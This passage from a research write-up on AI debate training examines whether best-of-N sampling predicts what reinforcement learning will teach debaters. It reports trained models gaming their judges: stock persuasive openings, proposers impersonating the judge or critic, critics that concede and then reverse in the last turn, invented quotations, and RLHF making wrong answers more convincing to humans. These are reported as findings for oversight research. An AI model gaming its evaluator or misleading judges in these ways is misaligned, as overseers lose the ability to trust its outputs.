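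They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and tracked the gold score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues include the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" According to a proxy with 12 million parameters, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. They note that single questions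 are much noisier than averages, and the pothole's score suggests that the gold model is also an imperfect judge of riddles.

They fitted one curve to the average gold score for each method, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The base policy's average score is set to zero. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy's size. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

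Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable at short distances. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they say it probably doesn't hold there. This is a problem for debate researchers because Bo16 is at d = 1.35, towards that end of the curve.

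The two formulas also imply that the best-of-N curve falls back to the base policy's level at four times the KL of its peak, while the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times the KL of its peak, whatever the coefficients.

### How much more KL training used

Gao and colleagues write that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, both as quality rises and as it later declines. They give no single multiple, and they plot the two methods on different KL axes. A single multiple would be misleading because the curves have different shapes, so the ratio depends on the gold score at which the methods are compared. Debate researchers therefore can't take a fixed ratio from the paper to convert KL between the two methods.

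The gap arises because the two methods move away from the base policy differently. Best-of-N always draws from the base policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a KL penalty, the total KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, doubling the length of a training run that has reached the KL of best-of-16 would quadruple its KL to about 7.3 nats. Best-of-N would need about 4,200 drafts to reach the same KL.

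Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that training reached at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it did not close the gap in true quality. In effect, the penalty stopped training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They conclude that KL works well for comparing different strengths of one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The proxy score worked better for that. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N.

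### Why best-of-N needs so little KL

Suppose that a researcher wants the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty of λ for each nat of KL. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where π(y) is its probability under the base policy and r(y) is its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds that they had before optimization. Changing those odds would add KL without adding reward.

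Best-of-N changes a response's probability only according to how the response ranks. Reinforcement learning training doesn't guarantee this, because a gradient step that makes winning arguments more likely may also change the model's tone, formatting or the phrases it uses most.

Best-of-N achieves a near-optimal win rate because it changes the probabilities of drafts in much the same way as the best possible policy would. The table shows the factor by which Bo16 and the best possible policy at the same KL each multiply a draft's probability, using the formula from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

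| Draft's rank under the judge | Bo16 | Optimum at 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 16 | 17 |
| 90th percentile | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 80th percentile | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Median | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The two policies disagree most, in relative terms, about poor drafts, which neither of them often produces.

Best-of-N is slightly less efficient if the goal is a high average score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that when scores follow a normal distribution, no policy with a KL of K can raise the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. At the KL of Bo16, that limit is 1.92, and Bo16 achieves 1.77. The square root in the limit also explains why d is a natural unit for the curves above.

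The same assumption gives a rough conversion between N and the penalty λ. The penalized optimum has the same average score as Bo16 when λ is 0.57 standard deviations of the score, and as Bo1000 when λ is 0.31. So matching a penalty about half as large takes roughly sixty times as many drafts. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar conversion, also under strong assumptions.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if a policy stays within a KL limit and its average reward is ε below the best possible within that limit, its KL from the best policy is at most ε times a known constant. Researchers can use this bound to test a trained debater, taking the reward to be an argument's percentile among the base policy's drafts, as ranked by the judge. At 1.84 nats the constant is about 17, and Bo16's arguments average the 94th percentile.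 A trained debater with the same KL whose arguments average the 93rd percentile must then be within about 0.2 nats of the optimum, and therefore write much the same arguments as Bo16.

Yang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N and the KL-limited optimum become equivalent for long outputs when N is the exponential of the KL limit. Their proof assumes that the model picks every token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of a debate argument. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same comparison for outputs in which tokens depend on earlier ones.

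All of these results compare best-of-N with the ideal solution to a KL-limited problem. They don't show that real training reaches that solution, and the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues fell well short of it. Khan called best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning, which is true of the ideal solution but, on this evidence, not of PPO at equal KL.

Aouad and colleagues' experiments leave the same gap. They repeated the gold-model design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. The peak gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This held both for best-of-N and for exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses according to the formula for the penalized optimum. However, tilting does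 not change the model's weights, and Aouad and colleagues name policy training as future work.

### What goes wrong at large N

Best-of-N's near-optimality is defined by the judge's scores, so it doesn't guarantee high true quality when those scores are wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst case in which the loss in true quality is proportional to √N times the reward model's typical error on the base policy's drafts.

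A simplified example shows why. Suppose a judge scores arguments from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, and all of it comes from one kind of argument, which the judge overrates. If that kind turns up three times in N drafts on average, best-of-N will have at least one to choose from about 95% of the time. For Bo16, such arguments make up 19% of the base policy's drafts, so the judge can overrate each by only 0.12. For Bo1000, they make up 0.3%, so the judge can overrate each by 0.91 with the same root-mean-square error.

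A judge that looks accurate on ordinary drafts can therefore still lead a strong optimizer to overrated arguments. Best-of-N limits the damage because it makes no argument more than N times as likely, but training can keep raising the probability of an overrated argument for as long as the judge rewards it. This makes the judge's average error on the base policy's drafts a poor predictor of how a long run will end.

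*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing harder for an imperfect reward must eventually reduce true quality. One of its remedies, HedgeTune, looks for the selection strength at which to stop before that happens. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the selection pessimistic. Both approaches make sense for getting good answers from best-of-N, but a researcher using it to preview training should leave them out unless the training run will include a similar safeguard, because they suppress the failure that the experiment is supposed to detect.

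Theoretical assessments of best-of-N also depend on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) responds to the 2025 worst-case analysis by measuring win rate instead of average reward, and its result is more favorable to best-of-N. The two measures coincide when the reward is binary, such as when a program either passes or fails its tests. This makes best-of-N a reasonable choice for debates about checkable answers, but overoptimization is still possible because the judge's score can differ from the test result.

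### Does the slope carry over to debate?

Arcadia Alignment builds on the finding that gold and proxy scores are similarly related under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The group considers best-of-N a weak optimizer, so the accuracy it reaches may partly reflect the limits of selection. It expects the slope of proposer accuracy against win rate to be more durable than the accuracy reached, since training should move further along a similar curve. But it adds that the correspondence between the two methods is "subtle in the two-player regime".

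Even with one player, a slope measured over a short stretch can't show where the curve will turn. Take the best-of-N formula with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. At Bo16, the gold score has reached 79% of its maximum and is still rising at nearly half its initial rate. It peaks at 6.25 nats, which would take about 1,400 drafts to reach. A training run could pass that point, and a straight line fitted up to Bo16 would not predict the decline.

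Some of Arcadia Alignment's curves were starting to bend down with a critic present, which it reads as a possible early sign of overoptimization. Researchers should therefore report the bend as well as the slope. They can also use Gao and colleagues' test, which fits a curve to the results at smaller values of N and checks whether it predicts the results at larger ones.

The choice of axis also affects the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues plotted scores with no upper limit, while a win rate can't exceed 100%. Going from 90% to 95% takes almost twice the change in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) that going from 50% to 60% does. A curve of accuracy against win rate can therefore steepen near the top just because the win rate is close to its maximum. Plotting accuracy against the log-odds of winning avoids much of this effect.

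A more serious problem is that the opponent changes during training. In the 2022 experiment, the proxy was a fixed function, so a score of 1 meant the same thing throughout a run. In self-play, the proposer's win rate also depends on a critic that is learning. Suppose a proposer goes from winning 60% of debates against the original critic to winning 80%, while the critic improves enough to hold it to 55% in training. On a plot of accuracy against training win rate, the proposer appears to have moved backward. The formula for the optimum has the same problem, because the reward for an argument, and therefore the optimal policy, changes whenever the critic does.

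Measuring every proposer against one frozen critic puts their scores on the same scale. The two paths still differ, because a proposer trained against a changing critic may have learned defenses that don't help against the frozen one. That training would have increased its KL without raising its measured score.

A debate judge also differs from a proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses from the same model they later optimized. The proxies were therefore most accurate near the starting point and became less accurate as the policy moved away, which is the main reason Gao and colleagues give for the rise and fall in gold score. A debate judge is usually a general language model with a prompt, not a model fitted to the debater's drafts. It can be wrong from the beginning, as in the overfitting on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy fell without a critic. It might also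 stay accurate further from the base policy than a fitted proxy would. Either way, debate researchers can't assume they will see the early rise that appears in every curve of the 2022 paper.

For the same reason, debate researchers can't use the advice of Aouad and colleagues on how far to optimize. Their theory sets the KL budget according to the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and a prompted judge has no such number.

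One finding supports the transfer. Gao and colleagues trained a single policy across many prompts, so it could learn tricks that work on every question, which best-of-N cannot do. The relation between proxy and gold scores still looked similar to that for best-of-N. But they did not expect their models to be able to actively manipulate the reward model, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can. Researchers instruct debaters to persuade the judge, and today's debaters are far more capable than the 2022 models.

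The sign of the slope near the start is the result most likely to carry over from best-of-N to reinforcement learning, provided that the researcher measures it against the same critic and judge that training will begin with. The size of the slope is less certain, and neither the 2022 results nor the debate experiments support a forecast of where accuracy will peak.

### Which comparisons to make

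The safest way to compare a best-of-N debater with a trained one is to match their win rates against the same frozen opponent and with the same judge. The table covers the other common choices.

| What is equal | What the researcher compares | Is it meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| KL | One method at several strengths | Yes, with the same base policy and judge |
| KL | Best-of-N and a trained debater | Only to see how efficiently training raised the judge's score |
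| KL and average score percentile | Best-of-N and a trained debater | Yes. If both match, the arguments are nearly the same |
| Win rate against one frozen opponent | Best-of-N and a trained debater | Yes, for comparing accuracy |
| Win rate against each debater's own opponent | Best-of-N and a trained debater | No |
| Compute | Best-of-N and a trained debater | For choosing which to run, not for predicting training |

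To match win rates, the researcher tests the best-of-N debater at several values of N and the trained debater at several checkpoints, all against the unoptimized critic, then plots accuracy against win rate for both on one graph. If the curves overlap, best-of-N predicted the trained debater's accuracy well over that range. If the trained debater is less accurate at the same win rate, it has learned ways of winning that best-of-N did not produce. Beyond the highest win rate that best-of-N reaches, any prediction from it about the trained debater is an extrapolation. The researcher should also repeat the plot with a held-out judge.

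When compared only at equal KL, a best-of-N debater will usually look better than a trained one. Debaters with equal KL can also differ in ways that matter to a judge. In the experiments in *BoNBoN Alignment*, response length varied widely in ways the measured KL did not reflect, and other training methods with similar win rates changed length much more than best-of-N did. A debate researcher should therefore compare lengths directly.

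Comparing the two methods at equal compute helps a researcher plan a budget, but it doesn't measure how the two debaters argue. Best-of-N generates extra drafts for every question, while training is done once. A training run like that of Wells and colleagues produces 51,200 debates. If each debater writes one argument per debate, Bo16's extra drafts match the run's total number of arguments after about 3,400 questions, leaving aside the compute for scoring and for updating the weights. Which method uses less compute therefore depends on how many questions the researcher needs to answer.

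Before committing to reinforcement learning, a researcher with open weights can also fine-tune the debater to imitate its own best-of-N output and test it on new questions without selection. In *BoNBoN Alignment*, imitating only the winning drafts brought little improvement, but a method that learned from both the best and the worst draft in each pool came much closer to the win rate of best-of-N. If the fine-tuned debater wins more often on new questions but is less accurate than best-of-N at the same win rate, then fine-tuning has changed what the debater learned, even before any self-play.

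## What happened when debaters were trained

Few groups have trained language models to debate, and they have measured different outcomes. In 2023 Radhakrishnan, at Anthropic, trained debaters to argue about hidden stories. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did the same with a small open model. Both experiments assigned each debater an answer, so neither could measure proposer accuracy. In 2026 two groups, Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, each trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, where the proposer chooses its own answer. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a more elaborate form of debate, and their models hardly changed.

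| Study | Debater | Judge | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 2, later trained alongside the debater | Stories hidden from the judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Stories hidden from the judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself | Competition mathematics |
| Kenton and colleagues | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Competition-style mathematics |
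| Guan and Hou | Llama 3 models, 1B to 8B | An estimator of the same size, with stronger models checking the last claim | Stories that both sides can read |

Of these researchers, only Radhakrishnan also applied best-of-N to the same debaters. For the other studies, the closest best-of-N results come from different models on similar tasks.

### Persuasiveness

In an experiment at Anthropic, Radhakrishnan used the same reading-comprehension dataset as Khan and colleagues, with 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward was the judge's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) for the debater's own answer minus its logit for the other answer. Radhakrishnan then rated debaters from several points in training, each at several values of N, on one Elo scale. Ratings rose with training and with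 N, and a trained debater improved further when the judge also chose among its drafts.

The gains from training and selection would stack even if the two methods did exactly the same thing, so stacking doesn't show that training taught the debater something selection could not supply. If training had turned the debater into its own best-of-4, choosing the best of 16 drafts from that debater would be the same as choosing the best of 64 from the original model. In the ideal case, the gains of 241 and 482 Elo points would add up to the 723 points that Bo64 earns. Stacking does show that 50 training steps left room for further gains with this judge.

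Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. They then used a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to favor the better one. For each pair, one debater wrote two versions of a speech. The researchers continued the two-turn debate to the end from each version and scored the version by the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. They did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs and retraining from the same starting model. They drew new samples from an improved debater only once, so training had little chance to build on earlier improvements. This is closer to Valentine's "moderate amounts of RL training" than to a long run.

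The trained debater beat its starting model 82.5% of the time. In the ideal case, best-of-N sampling beats the starting model with probability N/(N + 1), so that win rate corresponds to N = 4.7, or roughly best-of-5.

Real selection might need many more than five drafts to match this debater, since even Bo16 gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only a 77.4% win rate in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The two win rates aren't directly comparable, though. When the judge favors the same answer whoever defends it, Khan and colleagues credit each debater with one win. Arnesen and colleagues instead average the judge's confidence over both debates and give the win to whichever debater did better overall. This moves win rates further from 50%.

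The starting model also complicates the conversion, because it had already learned from heavily selected arguments before DPO began. Of the 2,574 debate speeches it learned to imitate, 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with Bo32.

Arnesen and colleagues' tests of different rewards show another limit of the comparison. Best-of-N picks the same draft whether the score is the judge's confidence, the logarithm of that confidence or the logit, because all three rank the drafts in the same order. But the choice mattered in training, where a debater trained on plain confidence beat the logarithm version in 59% of matches and the logit version in 58%. All three beat ordinary DPO, which uses only which speech was better, not by how much. Two training runs with the same judge can therefore produce debaters of different strength, even though best-of-N would give the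 same prediction for both.

### Judge accuracy

In the Anthropic experiment, Radhakrishnan trained the judge to predict the correct answers from the debates. Its accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. These figures average over all the debaters, so the rise reflects a better judge more than better arguments. A blind judge, which had the same training but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the real judge had not simply learned which answers tend to be right.

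Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against debater Elo, found that stronger debaters did not make the judge much more accurate, and suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. The plot covers debaters strengthened by training and by selection, so a best-of-N experiment on these debaters would have led to the correct forecast that training would barely raise judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues' later tournament, which used longer debates and a mix of models, would have led to a forecast of higher accuracy.

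Arnesen and colleagues found that fully training the debater raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points over the starting model, or about 17 more correct verdicts on 433 questions. They kept the judge fixed and did not train the debater to make the judge accurate.

The earlier best-of-N results were in the same direction, and for a similar reason. Khan and colleagues' selected debaters used more verified quotations than unselected ones, and the trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The two methods had different results for consultants. Judge accuracy fell as selection made consultants more persuasive, but it stayed level when Arnesen and colleagues trained them, even though the trained consultants convinced the judge more often. The judge may account for this difference. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with untrained consultants 72% of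 the time, so Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make it agree less often.

Replies to the opponent seemed to matter little. Judges were as accurate after one turn, when neither side had seen the other's case, as after two. When the judge read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Selecting against a dummy opponent therefore probably loses little on a task like this.

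### Proposer accuracy

Wells and colleagues used the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions. In their shorter format, the proposer gives a solution and the critic attacks it. The longer format adds a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. They compared both formats with a proposer that only has to convince the judge and with one rewarded directly for correct answers.

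Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training on the judge's approval alone but worse than training on correct answers. With Qwen3-30B as judge, the runs were hard to tell apart because that judge could recognize nearly all correct solutions from the start.

With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy kept rising even after the judge began to reject most correct solutions. The training method helps explain this. The proposer makes eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below their average. So a critic that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the training signal.

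Kenton and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge-only baseline. They add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, but that a limit of 768 tokens per response held it back. If so, some of the gain may come from the model learning to fit its solutions into the limit.

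Arcadia Alignment's results with a critic suggest that best-of-N sampling would probably have predicted the rise in proposer accuracy. It probably would not have predicted what the critic would learn.

The training run cost about $250 with an open model, while Arcadia Alignment's $500 per question was for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wells and colleagues paid $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million generated tokens. At those prices, nested sampling on a small model is expensive only when the tree is deep. If every response reached the 768-token limit, the same tree with rebuttals would cost about $23 per question before judging, so $250 would cover about eleven questions. Without rebuttals, the tree would cost less than a dollar per question, and $250 would cover more than 250 questions.

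Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment on problems that their model had not mastered. When the proposer trained on the judge's approval alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. When a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so at its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on approval alone and training on correct answers.

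The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without answer keys can't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower training rather than from debate. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to exploit the judge. A longer baseline run at the lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference in peaks, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

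The proposer started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, so even the baseline gained about six points before it declined. Best-of-N on the starting model would probably have shown the gain. A researcher who ran only that test would have expected training on the judge's approval to work and missed the later decline.

### The habits that training produced

Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge, the debater at Anthropic learned a stock opening for wrong answers. It conceded that the right answer might seem correct "at first glance" and then claimed that a closer look favored the other one. The formula worked on the judge, and the debater came to use it every time. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem. The formula is ordinary English, so some of the untrained model's drafts probably contained it, and best-of-16 might have picked a few of them. Among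 the selected arguments, it would have looked like an occasional turn of phrase.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar problem. It showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them. The setting resembles consultancy, since there was no opponent to object.

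An opponent seems to reduce this effect. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether their models' gains carried over to GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in training. The correlation between win rates under the training judge and under GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so more of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge used in training. The consultants also became repetitive. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

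In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the proposer learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When a critic was also being trained, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but did not learn to impersonate the judge or the critic.

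In Wells and colleagues' runs, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer format, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps. Selecting the critic's turns one at a time would have worked against this tactic, because a turn in which the critic agrees with the proposer scores poorly.

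Kenton and colleagues controlled their critic's behavior by limiting it to 150 words or fewer, though it still complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Even so, proposer accuracy in these runs held up better with a critic than without one.

Their results also suggest how to write prompts for a best-of-N experiment. They prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions honestly or to argue as strongly as possible against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both prompts. Proposers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore the instruction, and reached a similar peak accuracy. Best-of-N can't remove a prompt's influence this way, because every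 draft comes from a model that is still following the prompt. Researchers using best-of-N to preview training should therefore prompt the critic to attack from the start, as Arcadia Alignment did.

All of these debaters trained against model judges, and human judges may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, untrained copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological claims. The researchers first arranged for about half of the human judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Reading the debates then raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a test without such prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

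### A run in which the debater barely learned

Guan and Hou trained models for prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can hide an error in an argument that is too hard to check. In the newer protocol, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as least accurate, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches one simple enough to verify. In theory, this rewards an honest prover if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small errors in them don't overturn the main claim.

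Neither condition held in the experiment. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated without steadily improving, even though the researchers trained it directly on verified answers. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into behavior that gradient-based training can learn, and they call the failure structural. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. Their abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned much. In the main runs, they updated the prover at most 20 times, once every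 five iterations for up to 100 iterations. Larger models did no better, but the 8B model took four days to complete 120 iterations, so they could not train it for long.

Best-of-N would have been a useful check before this run. The researchers could have sampled 50 ways of breaking down each claim, played each one out several times and picked the one with the highest average reward. They would then have had to play out each winner again, since its high score might have been luck. If the winners earned no more than average the second time, the reward was mostly noise at the starting point and gave the model little to learn from. If they earned more, the run's result more likely came from too few updates, a poor choice of training settings or the size of the model.

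### Calibrating best-of-N on a small model

These studies don't provide a conversion between N and training steps that holds for other models or tasks. A researcher who plans to rely on best-of-N with a frontier model can first measure a conversion on a small open model by running both best-of-N and training on the same setup.

1. **Choose a task with room to improve.** The proposer should fail often, and the judge should be clearly weaker than the debaters. Otherwise the runs may be as hard to tell apart as Wells and colleagues' were with the stronger judge. Use the same prompts and word limits for selection and training, and keep a judge from another model family out of both.

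2. **Run best-of-N before training.** Draw 50 proposals for each test question and 50 critiques of each proposal, and calculate proposer accuracy and win rate at several values of N. Write down what these results predict, including whether accuracy will rise and whether a critic will help. A written prediction makes it harder to explain away a mismatch later.

3. **Train under three conditions.** Train one proposer on the judge's approval alone, one against a frozen critic and one against a critic that is also learning. Use at least three random seeds for each, and give the proposers the same learning rate and number of updates. At Wells and colleagues' prices, nine runs would cost at most about $2,250, and trees without rebuttals for 200 test questions would add less than $200 before judging.

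4. **Check that the debaters are still learning.** In self-play, the win rate can stay level while both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each saved version of the proposer and critic against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the same run. Their critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and their proposer at about 40%. Checkpoints after that point add little evidence about longer optimization.

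5. **Compare persuasiveness.** For each saved proposer, find the N at which best-of-N is equally persuasive, with the frozen critic as the opponent and under both judges. If this N keeps rising under the training judge but levels off under the held-out one, the proposer is increasingly learning to please a single judge.

6. **Compare accuracy at equal win rates.** Plot accuracy against win rate as described earlier, with a separate curve for each training condition. If the frozen-critic curve stays close to the best-of-N curve for longer than the learning-critic curve does, best-of-N is mainly a preview of training against a fixed opponent.

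7. **Compare the transcripts.** Mix unselected drafts, best-of-16 winners and arguments from several checkpoints, and have someone label the strategies without knowing where each text came from. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates in this way. That is enough to notice a habit that appears in most arguments, but a habit that appears in one argument in twenty has about a 21% chance of being absent from 30 of them. A few hundred transcripts per group would give a better picture, and another model can do the first round of labeling if a person checks a sample.

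8. **Repeat with a larger debater and the same judge.** A stronger debater may find the judge's weaknesses after fewer updates, so the range over which best-of-N is a good preview could shrink as debaters improve. If it shrinks noticeably between two small models, the researcher should expect it to be shorter still for a frontier model.

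## Strategies that selection cannot reach, and how to look for them

Best-of-N makes no argument more than N times as likely, and the same limit holds for a strategy, meaning a tactic that a reader could recognize in many different arguments. If the base policy uses a strategy in a share c of its drafts (the strategy's coverage), then the share of best-of-N's winners that use it is at most

1 − (1 − c)^N

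This is the chance that at least one of the N drafts uses the strategy. Best-of-N selects such a draft that often only if the judge always prefers drafts that use the strategy. The chance is at most N × c.

### A winning strategy with coverage of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a strategy wins almost every debate, but the base policy uses it in only one draft out of 10,000. Bo16 uses it in 0.16% of its arguments, so a researcher who reads 300 of them has a 38% chance of seeing it at least once.

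A trained debater could use the same strategy constantly without moving far from the base policy. If it uses the strategy in half of its arguments and otherwise writes as before, its KL divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9999) = 3.9 nats

Best-of-N has the same KL when N is about 134, and at that point it uses the strategy in only 1.3% of its arguments. It would need about 6,900 drafts per argument to use the strategy half the time.

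This is consistent with the finding that best-of-N has a nearly optimal win rate for its KL, because that win rate measures how often a selected argument outranks a random draft, and an ordinary argument in the top 1% already outranks 99% of drafts. The rare strategy matters when it wins debates that even the best ordinary arguments lose. Suppose ordinary arguments win 50% of debates against a certain opponent, the best of them win 60%, and the rare strategy wins 95%. Best-of-134 then wins about 60% of debates, while the debater that uses the strategy half the time wins 72.5%.

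Training can make a rare strategy more common, but only if the model tries it often enough. At its starting rate, this strategy would appear only about five times in a training run like that of Wells and colleagues.

Five uses may be too few. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works, so switching tools after two failures works better. The researchers varied how often the pre-training games showed a switch of tools, then applied GRPO. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem, and it can teach the model to switch only if at least one of those attempts switches and wins.

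The researchers calculated the expected number of such groups from the base model before training, and this number predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. The table applies the same calculation to a 100-step debate run with 6,400 groups of eight attempts.

| Coverage | Bo16 arguments that use the strategy | Bo1000 arguments that use it | Training groups that contain it |
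|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | 490 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 1.0% | 0.5 |

If the puzzle thresholds held for debate, the run would probably miss the strategy with coverage of 1 in 10,000. An even chance of learning it would take about 700 steps, or roughly $1,700 at the prices Wells and colleagues paid. In the original 100 steps, training would have an even chance of learning a strategy with coverage of about 1 in 1,500, which Bo16 would use in only 1% of its arguments. Strategies with coverage between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 100 are therefore the most likely to surprise a researcher, because training has a good chance of learning them and Bo16 seldom uses them.

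These thresholds are only a rough guide for debate. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters, and lower learning rates doubled or tripled the number of groups a run needed. Ordinary arguments also win often in debate, so a rare winning argument stands out less from the rest of its group.

Training can also make a rare strategy rarer. When the switch was too rare for any run to learn, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that training reduced the base model's small probability of using it by between a quarter and a half, because the key still won most games. The outcome near the threshold depended heavily on luck, and splitting one budget into eight restarts cut the share of seeds that learned the switch from nine in ten to three in ten. A researcher who calibrates best-of-N against training should therefore include one long run, since several short ones could all miss the same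 strategy.

### Habits that help a little on every question

A larger N helps reveal rare strategies that win decisively, but it does little to reveal a habit that helps slightly on every question. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a certain phrase, which raises the judge's score by half a standard deviation. The phrase seldom decides which of sixteen drafts wins, because the drafts differ by more than that for other reasons. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the phrase appears in 2.2% of winning drafts under Bo16 and 4.5% under Bo1000.

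Training can add up this small advantage across questions. The phrase would appear about 512 times in 51,200 arguments, and a debater could end up using it every time, with a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the original model. The stock opening that the debater at Anthropic learned was a habit of this kind.

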